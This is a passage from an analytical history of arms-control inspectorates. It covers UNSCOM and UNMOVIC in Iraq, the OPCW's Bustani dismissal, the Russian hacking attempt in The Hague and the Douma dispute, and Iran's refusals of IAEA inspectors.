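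Those involved disagreed about how much the spying contributed to UNSCOM's end. Kay thought that Iraq had undermined the commission and that Ritter's revelations had ended it. Ritter replied that UNSCOM had survived seven years of the same Iraqi behaviour, so something else must have changed, and he blamed American policy. Albright had declared in 1997 that sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone, which Ritter argued left Iraq no reason to cooperate. The order of events does not fully support either account. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the bombing in December. All this happened before newspapers described the eavesdropping, so publication did not stop the inspections, but it made them much harder to restart under the same name.

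### A special case?

American officials maintained, with some reason, that UNSCOM set no precedent for other inspectorates. The Security Council had imposed UNSCOM under threat of force on a country that had just lost a war, whereas states voluntarily accept inspection under most arms control treaties. Resolution 687 and later resolutions also called on governments to help UNSCOM, and Washington could claim that sharing intelligence was part of that duty. That justification would not apply to an inspectorate that states had joined by choice.

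But a legal distinction does little to help a government guess whether the next inspection team will include spies. Relays with hidden antennas would work just as well in a country that had invited the inspectors in. John Ruggie, an assistant secretary-general, said in January 1999 that the allegations, if true, would pose a serious challenge for multilateral arms control. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found officials worried about other UN disarmament operations. After the March report, Annan, Butler and Ekeus all expressed concern about verifying future agreements. In 1999 they were all predicting damage that they could not measure. Butler had also described UNSCOM as an experiment, meant to prove that an international team could go into a country and destroy its weapons, so its failure in Iraq would probably influence views of inspections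 elsewhere, as its success might have.

France wanted an inspection system that did not rely on officials on loan from governments. In late March 1999, a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported that inspections in Iraq should continue and, if anything, become more intrusive. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The panel also advised UNSCOM to use the UN's own employees wherever possible and to limit monitoring to what the Security Council's resolutions required. Butler left at the end of June (Scoblic 1999, *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*). The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, an inspectorate designed to keep intelligence services out.

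## UNMOVIC, 1999–2003: an inspectorate rebuilt to keep intelligence services out

The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) waited almost three years for Iraq to let it in and then inspected for less than four months. Its founders tried to fix the problems of its predecessor, UNSCOM, by changing who paid the inspectors, where they came from and what they could tell governments. But the intelligence services these rules were meant to keep out had far better equipment than UNMOVIC and little reason to obey them.

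### Four years without inspectors

UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the bombing, and none returned under the Security Council's mandate until November 2002. Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999) contains the findings of the panel that the Council asked to find a way for inspectors to return. The panel warned that every month of absence made it harder to re-establish a baseline, the record of each site's contents that inspectors need to notice changes.

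UNMOVIC's own history, *Observations and Lessons Learned*, concludes that monitoring halted Iraq's secret missile projects in the early 1990s and that Iraq resumed banned missile work only during the gap in monitoring between 1999 and 2002. An inspectorate has an interest in concluding that monitoring works, but the missiles that inspectors found in 2003 support the conclusion.

UNSCOM had kept its search for old weapons separate from its routine monitoring of factories because it expected Iraq to make a full declaration first, which Iraq never did. The Amorim panel proposed merging the two tasks, so that inspectors on a monitoring visit could also pursue unanswered questions about the past. The panel could offer Iraq an inspectorate with "a clear United Nations identity" in return for this closer scrutiny.

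The panel accused nobody of spying, and Butler's deputy, Charles Duelfer, was one of its members. But some of its advice seems to respond closely to the American operations. Less than four weeks after the Washington Post reported that antennas had been hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays, the panel recommended specifications for all monitoring equipment, "including power units", and suitably qualified people to maintain it. It also wanted the UN to buy new monitoring technology independently, do more of its own laboratory analysis and draw its own conclusions from aerial photographs.

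### Resolution 1284

On 17 December 1999, the Security Council adopted most of these ideas in *Resolution 1284 (1999)*. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which had the same right to immediate and unrestricted access anywhere in Iraq. UNMOVIC's head was to recruit international civil servants from as many countries as possible and train them.

It also changed what Iraq stood to gain. Sanctions would end only once Iraq had disarmed, but the Council said it intended to suspend most civilian trade sanctions before then, for 120 days at a time, if Iraq cooperated fully for 120 days once the new monitoring was running. If the head of UNMOVIC or of the IAEA reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the suspension would lapse on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. A single official's judgment could therefore bring sanctions back, so every government had a reason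 to care who held the post and who advised him.

Inside Defense reported that eleven members voted for the resolution, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Iraq rejected it outright. Hans Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister who had run the IAEA until 1997, took over UNMOVIC in March 2000 and started hiring staff, although Iraq refused to admit them.

### Who employs the inspectors

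The United Nations (2000) published Blix's organisational plan in April. Its main change was to make most of UNMOVIC's staff UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had depended on staff whom governments lent and paid. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Specialists who joined for a single mission would get UN contracts too. Blix could still personally approve an expert at a government's expense, but only in special circumstances.

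RFE/RL's *Hans Blix Discusses UNMOVIC Organization* (2000) reports how Blix explained the reasoning to the newspaper Al-Hayat. He said that UNSCOM's personnel had remained under their governments' control, "or at least they had the sense of loyalty". A UN salary reduces a government's control over inspectors more than it reduces their loyalty. A missile engineer on a short contract might return to a defence ministry, where colleagues could ask what he had seen, and Butler had taken it for granted that UNSCOM's inspectors answered such questions. The Amorim panel wanted every employee to sign an enforceable agreement, but conceded that this would need the full cooperation of governments, including those that might be asking the questions.

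A contract also could not reveal whether someone already worked for an intelligence service. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, Blix said it was conceivable that some UNSCOM staff had held two jobs at once, and promised to throw out anyone he found doing the same. When his inspectors reached Baghdad in 2002, he told Reuters that he could not rule out spies on the team, according to an extract that the Institute for Public Accuracy circulated. He was probably right not to rule them out, since he had few ways to find a spy placed by a competent service.

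The second change, recruiting from a wider range of countries, was a response to the belief that the United States, and to a lesser degree Britain, ran UNSCOM. UNMOVIC's staff later acknowledged that the close help of a few governments had created this impression. A mixed team makes it harder for one government to dominate an inspection, and inspectors from rival countries may notice each other's odd behaviour. But it also means that more governments can question an inspector when she gets home. Blix said that recruiting would be much harder in some regions, notably Africa, because they had no specialists in these weapons.

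Training was the third change. UNSCOM's inspectors knew weapons but often had little preparation for searching a hostile country, and they learned on the job. UNMOVIC required specialists to complete its own course before joining its roster. The first course, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, described as a six-week programme, covered a core staff of about 40. Trainees studied weapons technology, monitoring methods, national sensitivities and how to handle confrontations. UNSCOM had designed its Shake the Tree inspections to provoke Iraqi officials. Blix said that he did not intend to provoke or humiliate anyone, but that UNMOVIC, not Iraq, would judge whether an inspection was humiliating.

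Training did little directly to stop espionage, but it gave inspectors a shared set of habits taught by the UN, so an inspector who took an interest in the air defences would be more conspicuous. It also left Iraq with fewer legitimate grievances to justify shutting inspectors out of a site.

### Intelligence in one direction

The fourth change was Blix's rule that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get none in return. UNSCOM had traded information with governments, and Blix had the impression that intelligence had come in through many channels and that different groups had handled it.

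Blix had one official, the head of an office for outside information, receive intelligence from governments. That official would assess each tip critically, because Blix thought there was almost as much disinformation as valid information. Blix could see the material himself, but the government that supplied it would decide whether anyone else could, and whether inspectors could act on it. He said he had used the same arrangement at the IAEA. He explained that his inspectors were looking for banned weapons and had no business finding out where Saddam Hussein was or where Iraq kept its anti-aircraft guns.

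Blix acknowledged one of the rule's gaps. UNMOVIC would have to tell intelligence agencies what interested it in order to get useful tips. An inspector who asked an agency whether a particular firm had sold fermenters to a particular plant would reveal something about the plant. The plan allowed such conversations, and inspectors probably could not have done the work without them.

UNMOVIC's legal position left a second gap. The IAEA's agreements oblige it to keep states' information confidential, but Blix pointed out that UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq and reported to the members of the Security Council. As a member, the United States was therefore entitled to UNMOVIC's findings. Under the rule, UNMOVIC could withhold raw notes and collateral information, but its official reports still described Iraqi missile factories to governments that were considering bombing them.

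UNMOVIC also still depended on borrowed aircraft and satellites. In 2000 the United States was still showing it satellite pictures, and in early 2003 it used American U-2 and French Mirage planes for reconnaissance. Rules on what UNMOVIC itself could disclose could not stop a government from studying the photographs its own planes took. Iraq had reason to fear this, because American and British forces were already gathering to invade when the flights began in mid-February 2003.

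### What independence cost

Many supporters of UNSCOM thought that the Council was throwing away a good inspectorate to appease Iraq. Ekeus later told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, that the Council had dissolved arguably the most successful inspection regime in disarmament history (*UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*). He blamed the British government more than the American one. De Messieres, summarising a discussion at the Washington Institute, a think tank, reported that some Council members were pressing Blix not to hire experienced arms-control professionals. If they had succeeded, a reform meant to keep out some governments would have let others weaken the team, which is also politicization.

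Blix replied that he wanted both new people and institutional memory. He gave UNSCOM's staff no automatic right to a job, but they could compete for one, and he counted their knowledge of Iraq in their favour. He also resisted Russia's wish for a special group of political advisers inside UNMOVIC to deal with friction with Iraq. He said he would listen to advisers who understood the views of Moscow, Washington and Beijing, and would use his own judgment if they disagreed. The long delay had done more damage than the hiring rules, because about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by the time he published his plan.

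He argued that independence and access to intelligence supported each other, because a government would share more if it knew that one discreet person would receive its tip and that nobody would pass it on without permission. The Amorim panel had made the same argument. It was sensible, but it assumed that governments held back mainly because they feared leaks, when some might have had no good intelligence to give.

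The evidence from 2003 partly supports the second explanation. In June, Blix told the BBC that his inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. American teams followed Washington's best leads after the invasion and found no stockpiles either. So even if Washington had kept those leads from UNMOVIC, as American critics could argue, it is difficult to blame the inspectorate's independence for the poor results.

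UNSCOM's small headquarters staff had both carried out inspections and analysed them, so they knew the sites well but had little time to think. At UNMOVIC, Blix separated the two jobs and planned to rotate people between them. UNMOVIC's staff later wrote that this arrangement had major shortcomings in practice.

### Sixteen weeks of inspections

UNMOVIC's rules had been public since April 2000, but Iraq refused to admit its inspectors until the autumn of 2002, when it agreed under the threat of an American invasion. The Security Council then gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in Resolution 1441. This timing is strong evidence that better safeguards did not win Iraq's consent by themselves. In the terms of the earlier illustration, the punishment for refusing had become enormous, so Iraq had to accept whether or not it trusted Blix's staff.

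Inspections began on 27 November 2002 and ended on 18 March 2003. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives UNMOVIC's total as 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 sites. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Council in January 2003 that he had 260 staff, 100 of them inspectors, and that Iraq had opened every site the inspectors wanted to see, with only one delay.

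UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it had given no notice of any inspection and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where a team was going. Butler had said the opposite about UNSCOM's inspections. Blix's tighter control of inspection plans may have helped. But Iraq now had less to hide than UNSCOM had supposed and much more to lose by obstructing a visit, so the contrast doesn't prove that UNMOVIC kept its secrets better.

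Most importantly, the inspectors judged that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. They supervised the destruction of 72 of these missiles, with about 25 left when they withdrew, and found 231 illegally imported engines. Their other finds were mostly remnants, including 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical weapons, a component of a cluster munition, and at most a litre of a chemical used to make mustard gas. They also watched Iraqis dig up bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991. Together with the bombs UNSCOM had found, these accounted for 128 of the 157 in question, and two contained traces of anthrax. Inspectors found no mobile weapons factories, and the IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

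The inspectors made less progress with witnesses. They asked for 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists and got 14, and they left Iraq before they could question people who had helped destroy the anthrax. Blix doubted how much such interviews could prove, because the witnesses still lived under a dictatorship.

In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) reported in June that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, apart from the missile. The long list of items that Iraq could not account for was no shorter. He warned that these items might exist, but that nobody should assume they did just because the paperwork was missing.

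By then American teams had visited more than 230 suspected sites and found no weapons, RFE/RL reported. The Iraq Survey Group, which then took over the search, did no better, even with free access to the country and senior Iraqi officials in custody. UNMOVIC, with 100 inspectors and sixteen weeks, had described Iraq's weapons more accurately than the governments preparing for war. The group's final report, which Duelfer signed in 2004, went further than UNMOVIC's conclusions by explaining what had happened to the programmes, but it contradicted little that Blix had told the Council.

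### Eavesdropping on the United Nations

On 2 March 2003 the Observer, a British newspaper, published a memo that Frank Koza, an NSA official, had sent on 31 January. Koza told GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping service, that the NSA was stepping up surveillance of Security Council members, and asked for its help. He named Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria, Guinea and Pakistan, whose votes the United States wanted for a resolution authorising war. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, had leaked the memo. British prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004.

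The memo is the only public document in this affair. Some commentators first suspected a forgery because the Observer's version had British spellings, which the newspaper's staff had introduced while preparing the text. Neither government formally confirmed the memo, though it is hard to see why Britain would have prosecuted Gun for leaking a fake. The memo shows what Koza requested, but not what the two agencies then collected. His request was about how governments would vote, and he did not ask for surveillance of UNMOVIC.

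The claims that UN officials were spied on rest on testimony. The day after Gun's case collapsed, Clare Short, who had been in the British cabinet before the war, said on BBC radio that British intelligence had spied on Kofi Annan and that she had read transcripts of his conversations. Tony Blair, the prime minister, called her irresponsible and would neither confirm nor deny the claim. Short is a good witness because she was describing what she had read herself, but nobody has published a transcript. Australia's ABC then reported, from unnamed intelligence sources, that agencies had listened to Blix's mobile phone whenever he was in Iraq. That claim is weaker because outsiders can't judge the sources.

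Blix told the Guardian that he suspected someone had bugged his home and office, but admitted he had no proof. He also said that shortly before the war an American official, John Wolf, had shown him photographs and refused to explain how he got them. Blix believed the photographs came from inside UNMOVIC, and thought that one of his staff might have handed them over or that someone had broken into a secure fax. If they did come from inside UNMOVIC, at least some of its records reached Washington despite the one-way rule.

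### Secrets and credibility

The rules gave Iraq's secrets real but limited protection. The UN contracts and the single channel for intelligence removed the arrangements that had made it easy to spy through UNSCOM. Nobody has produced evidence that a government used UNMOVIC's inspectors or equipment to eavesdrop on Iraq, but the inspections lasted only sixteen weeks, and the UNSCOM operations took years to come out. The rules governed only what UNMOVIC's staff chose to give away, so they offered little defence against a tapped phone, a disloyal employee or a borrowed spy plane.

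The rules did more for the inspectors' credibility, though not with the US government, whose opinion mattered most. After the invasion, RFE/RL reported, a majority of the Security Council wanted UNMOVIC back in Iraq, including members that had long distrusted UNSCOM. American officials opposed any immediate role for it, and some had criticised Blix as too soft on Iraq. They thought he was failing to find weapons that they were sure existed, not that he was spying for another country, so no employment rule could have satisfied them. The post-war search found no stockpiles of these weapons, but that came too late to affect the decision to invade.

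The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007. According to The Herald, there had been talk of preserving its expertise in a standing inspectorate that the UN could send to other countries, but none was created.

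## The chemical weapons organisation: a dismissed director, a hacking attempt and a disputed report

Unlike UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, which the Security Council created to deal with Iraq, the OPCW is a permanent body with 193 member states. It has worked from The Hague since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Its rules on staff and secrets are much more detailed than UNSCOM's were, but they did not stop the United States from pushing out the OPCW's first director-general in 2002. Nor did they apply to the Russian officers whom Dutch intelligence caught outside the headquarters in 2018 attempting to hack the organisation. In 2019, two OPCW inspectors were at the centre of a public dispute over whether the organisation had suppressed evidence about a chemical attack in Syria.

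### Rules for staff and secrets

The OPCW's highest authority is a Conference of all its member states. The Conference appoints the director-general for four years, on the recommendation of a smaller Executive Council, and can renew the appointment once. The inspectors are part of the director-general's staff, the Technical Secretariat. The convention forbids the director-general and all the staff to seek or take instructions from any government.

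The Secretariat also limits how long its staff may serve. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, rejected a complaint about this policy, according to the Law Office of Laurence C. Fauth's *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review* (2008). Turnover makes it harder for one person, or one government's favourite, to become entrenched. It also means people who have seen inside foreign chemical plants regularly leave to work elsewhere. Some return, including both inspectors in the Syrian dispute, who left after long service and came back years later at a lower grade.

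The OPCW's rules on secrets are in the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Every post has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see. The Secretariat must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state's activities. For inspectors, the notice of a proposed designation meets this requirement.

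During a visit, inspectors may ask only for what their mandate requires. They may not record anything they learn by chance that has no bearing on compliance, although they could still remember it. The inspected state may point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one plant can stay locked up there, and the final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

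Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave, and the Annex separately forbids disclosure after employment, with no time limit. The director-general investigates breaches, disciplines staff and, in serious cases, can lift an offender's legal immunity. But under the Annex the OPCW is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a state that loses a secret bears the loss itself.

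The director-general has the main responsibility for protecting confidential information and can classify material that a state has not marked as secret. A state that hands over its secrets therefore has reason to care who can remove the director-general.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the first director-general in May 1997. Three years later, a year before his first term ended, the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised his management and asked him to resign. He stayed, and in March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell well short of the required two thirds. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss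 him immediately, seven voted against and 43 abstained.

Washington accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and wrecking staff morale. When he challenged his dismissal at the ILO tribunal, the OPCW added that some members already had doubts about him in 2000 and had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been long enough to find one, since the members found his successor in two months. He argued that they had given in to an American threat to withhold funding. Outside the tribunal, he has said he was dismissed because he tried to bring Iraq into the convention while Washington was moving towards war there.

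The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, went in his favour. The OPCW had argued that no employment tribunal could review the dismissal because it was a political decision. The judges held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative act even when the motives are political. They called the stated reasons "extremely vague" and found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request of the United States". They reasoned that international officials would be exposed to pressure and political change if member states could dismiss a director-general at will. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, they said, but only after the accused had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

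The tribunal did not decide whether Bustani had managed the OPCW badly or why the United States wanted him gone. It assumed that the states that voted against him agreed with the American criticisms. The judgment is good evidence that a powerful member used its influence to change the leadership of an inspectorate, which is a form of politicization. But the case did not concern any inspection report, so the judgment is not evidence that anyone altered a finding.

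The speed of the affair would worry a state on bad terms with a major funder of the OPCW. Bustani was dismissed less than two months after the American request, and every later director-general has known that it could happen. The tribunal's judgment offers some protection, because it established that members need proper grounds and a fair hearing. But it came 15 months after the vote. Bustani did not ask for his job back, and the tribunal awarded him his pay to May 2005, 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. The OPCW had to pay these sums, which might be too small to deter a government determined to remove a director-general.

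### The hired car in The Hague

The Dutch government rarely discusses counter-intelligence operations, but on 4 October 2018 it described one publicly in detail. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had flown from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports on 10 April. Dutch military intelligence noticed them the next day and worked out, partly from a foreign partner's information, that they were preparing to hack a network from close range.

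On 13 April the men parked a hired car in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters. In the boot was equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network and capturing users' log-in details, with an antenna hidden under a jacket. The equipment was already running when the Dutch service intervened late that afternoon. The service escorted the four men out of the country the same day and kept what they left behind. One of their laptops contained research on an OPCW-accredited laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that investigates chemical weapons, and the men had train tickets to Switzerland for the following week.

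Russia acknowledged the men's trip but denied the accusations against them. VOA's *Moscow* reported that the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the men had been testing the Russian embassy's computer systems. DW's *Russia denies Dutch OPCW hacking claims* quotes him calling the trip "routine" and the affair "a misunderstanding", and pointing out that the men had not hidden when they arrived. He also said that Moscow had received no Dutch complaint at the time, according to Reuters' *Lavrov says Russians accused of spying in Netherlands were on 'routine' trip* (2018).

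The Dutch government has its own quarrels with Russia, but its evidence is detailed and much of it is physical. Work on the embassy's computers would explain why technicians travelled on diplomatic passports, but not why they hid an antenna in a car and pointed it at the OPCW. It is less certain what they hoped to find. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in England. Dutch officials said it was not clear whether the hacking attempt was linked to that investigation, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*.

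The car was one of several attempts. The OPCW (2018) said that it had seen more hostile activity on its networks since early that year and had taken countermeasures. In May, GRU officers posed as Swiss federal authorities to target OPCW officials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*. Confidential material was also getting out by some route. The day after the Dutch intervened, Lavrov publicly read from a secret laboratory report on the Skripal case and claimed that it pointed to a chemical made in the West. The OPCW answered that the chemical came from a control sample, used to check the laboratory's work. Al-Bab, a website that has long defended the OPCW's findings on Syria, describes the episode in *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026).

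The four men targeted the place where the inspectorate keeps what its inspectors bring back. None of them was an inspector, so this was not espionage through inspection, and a secrecy agreement is useless against such an attack. Russia is also a member of the OPCW and takes part in its decisions, so a state deciding what to hand over has to consider that other members might try to steal it. The Annex's best protection is probably the provision that lets sensitive papers stay at the inspected plant, because a hacker who breaks into the OPCW's systems in The Hague will not find them there.

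The OPCW did not catch the men itself. It said in a statement that the Netherlands, as host country, was responsible for protecting the headquarters. The arrangement worked, but it means that a government hostile to NATO must trust a NATO member's intelligence service to guard the declarations it makes to the OPCW.

### The Douma investigation

On 7 April 2018, six days before the Dutch intervention, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town on the outskirts of Damascus. Rescuers and residents blamed a gas attack by the Syrian government, and the United States and its allies bombed Syrian government sites within days. Syria and its ally Russia said rebels had staged the scene. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, a team mandated to establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible.

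The team published an interim report in July 2018 and its final report on 1 March 2019. In the final report, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and judged that the chemical was "likely" chlorine. Al-Bab (2019) noted that two yellow gas cylinders, one lying on a bed and the other on a balcony, were a "possible" source. Both sides have since read into the report, or demanded of it, much more certainty than these phrases express.

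In May 2019 a group of academics who disputed the official account published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from the air. That October a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, using the name "Alex", told a sympathetic panel in Brussels that managers had manipulated the evidence. WikiLeaks then published internal emails and drafts. Henderson took his case to members of the UN Security Council. According to a summary of his statement in United Nations (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He added that he held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

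The director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leaks, which his deputy led with help from outside investigators. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two men Inspectors A and B. The investigators found that Henderson had ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders and had recruited university professors to study the cylinders, misleading them into thinking that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained documents and images classified as "Highly Protected", the OPCW's most secret category. They also found that Whelan had kept discussing Highly Protected material with staff after he left in August 2018. They could not show that either man had passed the assessment to the website, and neither man cooperated with them.

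This may be the most troubling part of the affair for an inspected state. An experienced inspector under a secrecy agreement carried the most sensitive class of information out of the building on a USB drive, and the OPCW worked out what had happened only after a document appeared online. It responded by adding training, reviewing its rules and requiring staff to attest every year to their confidentiality obligations. Those measures might stop a careless employee, but they would do less to stop one who believed that his employer was hiding the truth.

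### Dissent and political direction

The critics' best argument concerns toxicology. Whelan (2026), writing in the Grayzone, an outlet that has campaigned for the dissenters, says that he and two colleagues consulted German military toxicologists in June 2018. By his account, the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of death of more than 40 victims, and the final report left out their opinion. He says the report also failed to mention that certain chlorinated compounds at the scene were at levels normal in nature. When he tried to raise this, Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement, and the chief of cabinet later told two staff members that the director-general's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan learned of that message because the OPCW gave it to the ILO tribunal in its defence. He adds that the chief of cabinet had been France's representative at the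 OPCW when France joined in bombing Syria over Douma.

The OPCW answers that the two men saw only part of the evidence. Henderson was never a member of the Fact-Finding Mission, though he helped it at some sites, and Whelan stayed at the command post in Damascus because he had not completed his field training. Whelan agreed in writing to the interim report and left six months before the final one. The team did most of its analysis in the last seven months of the investigation, when it examined many witness interviews, received laboratory results and consulted three independent experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Al-Bab adds that the final report dealt with most of the supposedly suppressed material from Whelan's draft, and that the draft never ruled out a chemical attack.

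This is a strong reply to Henderson, whose assessment competed with later specialist work he had not seen. It is weaker on the toxicologists, whom the OPCW consulted while Whelan was still on the team and whom the leak inquiry does not mention. But Whelan overstates his point when he claims that the missing evidence would have reversed the conclusions. The 2019 report was about whether someone had used a toxic chemical, and doubt about what killed the victims does not settle that.

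In January 2023 a separate OPCW unit, the Investigation and Identification Team, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian air force responsible. According to the OPCW (2023), at least one helicopter of the elite Tiger Forces dropped the two cylinders on two apartment buildings, and the chlorine killed 43 named people. That contradicts the toxicologists' opinion as Whelan describes it. The investigators interviewed dozens of witnesses and studied blood, urine, soil and building materials. They also tested and rejected Syria's claim that rebels had brought in bodies from elsewhere, as Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* reported. The new team worked for the same director-general, so it was not a fully independent check, but its account is better supported because it had a wider mandate and more evidence than either dissenter.

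Whelan believes that a few senior officials served "powerful external actors", but he documents that managers left out an opinion he thought decisive and then refused to talk to him. An organisation that had simply lost patience with a former employee could do both. To show political direction, he would need evidence such as a government's instruction about the findings or testimony from an official who had received one. The chief of cabinet's previous job is a fair reason for concern about a conflict of interest, and the OPCW would have been wise to let someone else handle the complaint. But the chief of cabinet sent the message about Whelan after the final report was out, so it cannot show that France shaped the report.

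In late 2025 the OPCW lost another case at the ILO tribunal, this time over its treatment of Whelan. The judges found that it had censured him without due process, and they awarded him 20,000 euros of the 350,000 he had first sought. Whelan presents the ruling as a vindication of the dissenters. Al-Bab objects that the case was about disciplinary procedure, not what happened in Douma, which seems right. Even so, the tribunal had now found that the OPCW punished both a director-general and an inspector without a fair process, and an inspector with an honest doubt might well hesitate to raise it.

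The Annex details how to punish a leak but gives inspectors no procedure for recording a scientific disagreement. Secrecy also made the dispute harder to settle. The OPCW did not identify its witnesses, for their safety, or its outside experts, to protect them from interference, so it was asking the public to trust conclusions it could not fully explain. A state with factories to protect would welcome this secrecy, but a state relying on the OPCW to expose a cheat might find that it leaves a sound report open to attack, especially when the accused has an ally inside the organisation. Al-Bab points out that in April 2019, weeks before Henderson's assessment became public, Russia sent the OPCW a critique of its work on the cylinders that closely resembled the assessment. The resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that Russia had already seen Henderson's work.

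Better evidence may still emerge. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and OPCW teams have been visiting suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria since March 2025. The new authorities have given them 37 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. Investigators will have to check where the papers came from, because the new authorities have their own reasons to want Assad's government blamed. But if the boxes contain air force records, investigators could use them to test the 2023 findings in a way they could not with the leaked emails.

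## Iran's refusals of IAEA inspectors, 2007–2023

The OPCW's secrecy rules depend on inspectors keeping their word after they leave a plant. A state that doubts they will can refuse to admit particular inspectors in the first place. Every standard IAEA inspection agreement gives the state this right, and Iran has used it repeatedly. In 2007 it rejected dozens of inspectors at once, and inspections continued much as before. Rejecting about eight in 2023 damaged inspections far more, because they included most of the team's experts in uranium enrichment.

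### The designation procedure

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state signs its own agreement, based on a model text called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 9 of the model requires the agency to get the state's consent to each inspector. Paragraph 85, quoted in teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), sets out the procedure for getting it. Iran's agreement, in force since May 1974, words both provisions almost identically, under the same numbers (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974).

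The director general sends Iran the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of an official he proposes as an inspector. Iran has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The director general may designate only someone Iran has accepted, so silence does not count as consent. If Iran later objects to a designated inspector, the director general withdraws the designation and must propose somebody else.

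Iran does not have to give a reason for refusing an inspector. The agreement does not limit how many people Iran may refuse, and the agency has no right to a replacement as skilled as the person it lost. An inspector whom Iran has accepted may still need a visa, which Iran has promised to issue "as quickly as possible".

Article 9 contains one check on abuse. If Iran's "repeated refusal" of inspectors would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors for "appropriate action". The agreement does not define any of these terms. The Board has stronger powers under other articles. It may call on Iran to take a step that is essential and urgent for verification, and it may report Iran to the Security Council if it finds that the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. These measures all depend on enough governments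 being willing to confront Iran.

The IAEA's 1961 rules, which predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already gave states 30 days to respond to a proposed inspector and let them object to an inspector later. Iran did not negotiate these rights specially.

### Refusals in 2007, 2010 and 2019

On 23 December 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, if taken far enough, material for bombs. Less than four weeks later, Iran wrote to the IAEA objecting to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) shows that the same letter also rejected ten people the agency had proposed as replacements for departing staff. The figure of 38 in news reports therefore omitted these ten.

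McDonough (2007), in *Iran Bars 38 IAEA Inspectors*, reported that the foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said Iran was within its rights. An unnamed Iranian diplomat gave two reasons in *Iran Bars 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007), a report by IRNA, the state news agency. He said that Iran would bar inspectors whose governments were behind measures such as the resolution until those governments changed their policy. He also accused a Belgian inspector, whom Iran had tried to exclude earlier, of leaking confidential information to other countries and the press. The first reason was unrelated to any inspector's conduct, and the second would have been a good reason if true, but the only support for it is an anonymous official's word.

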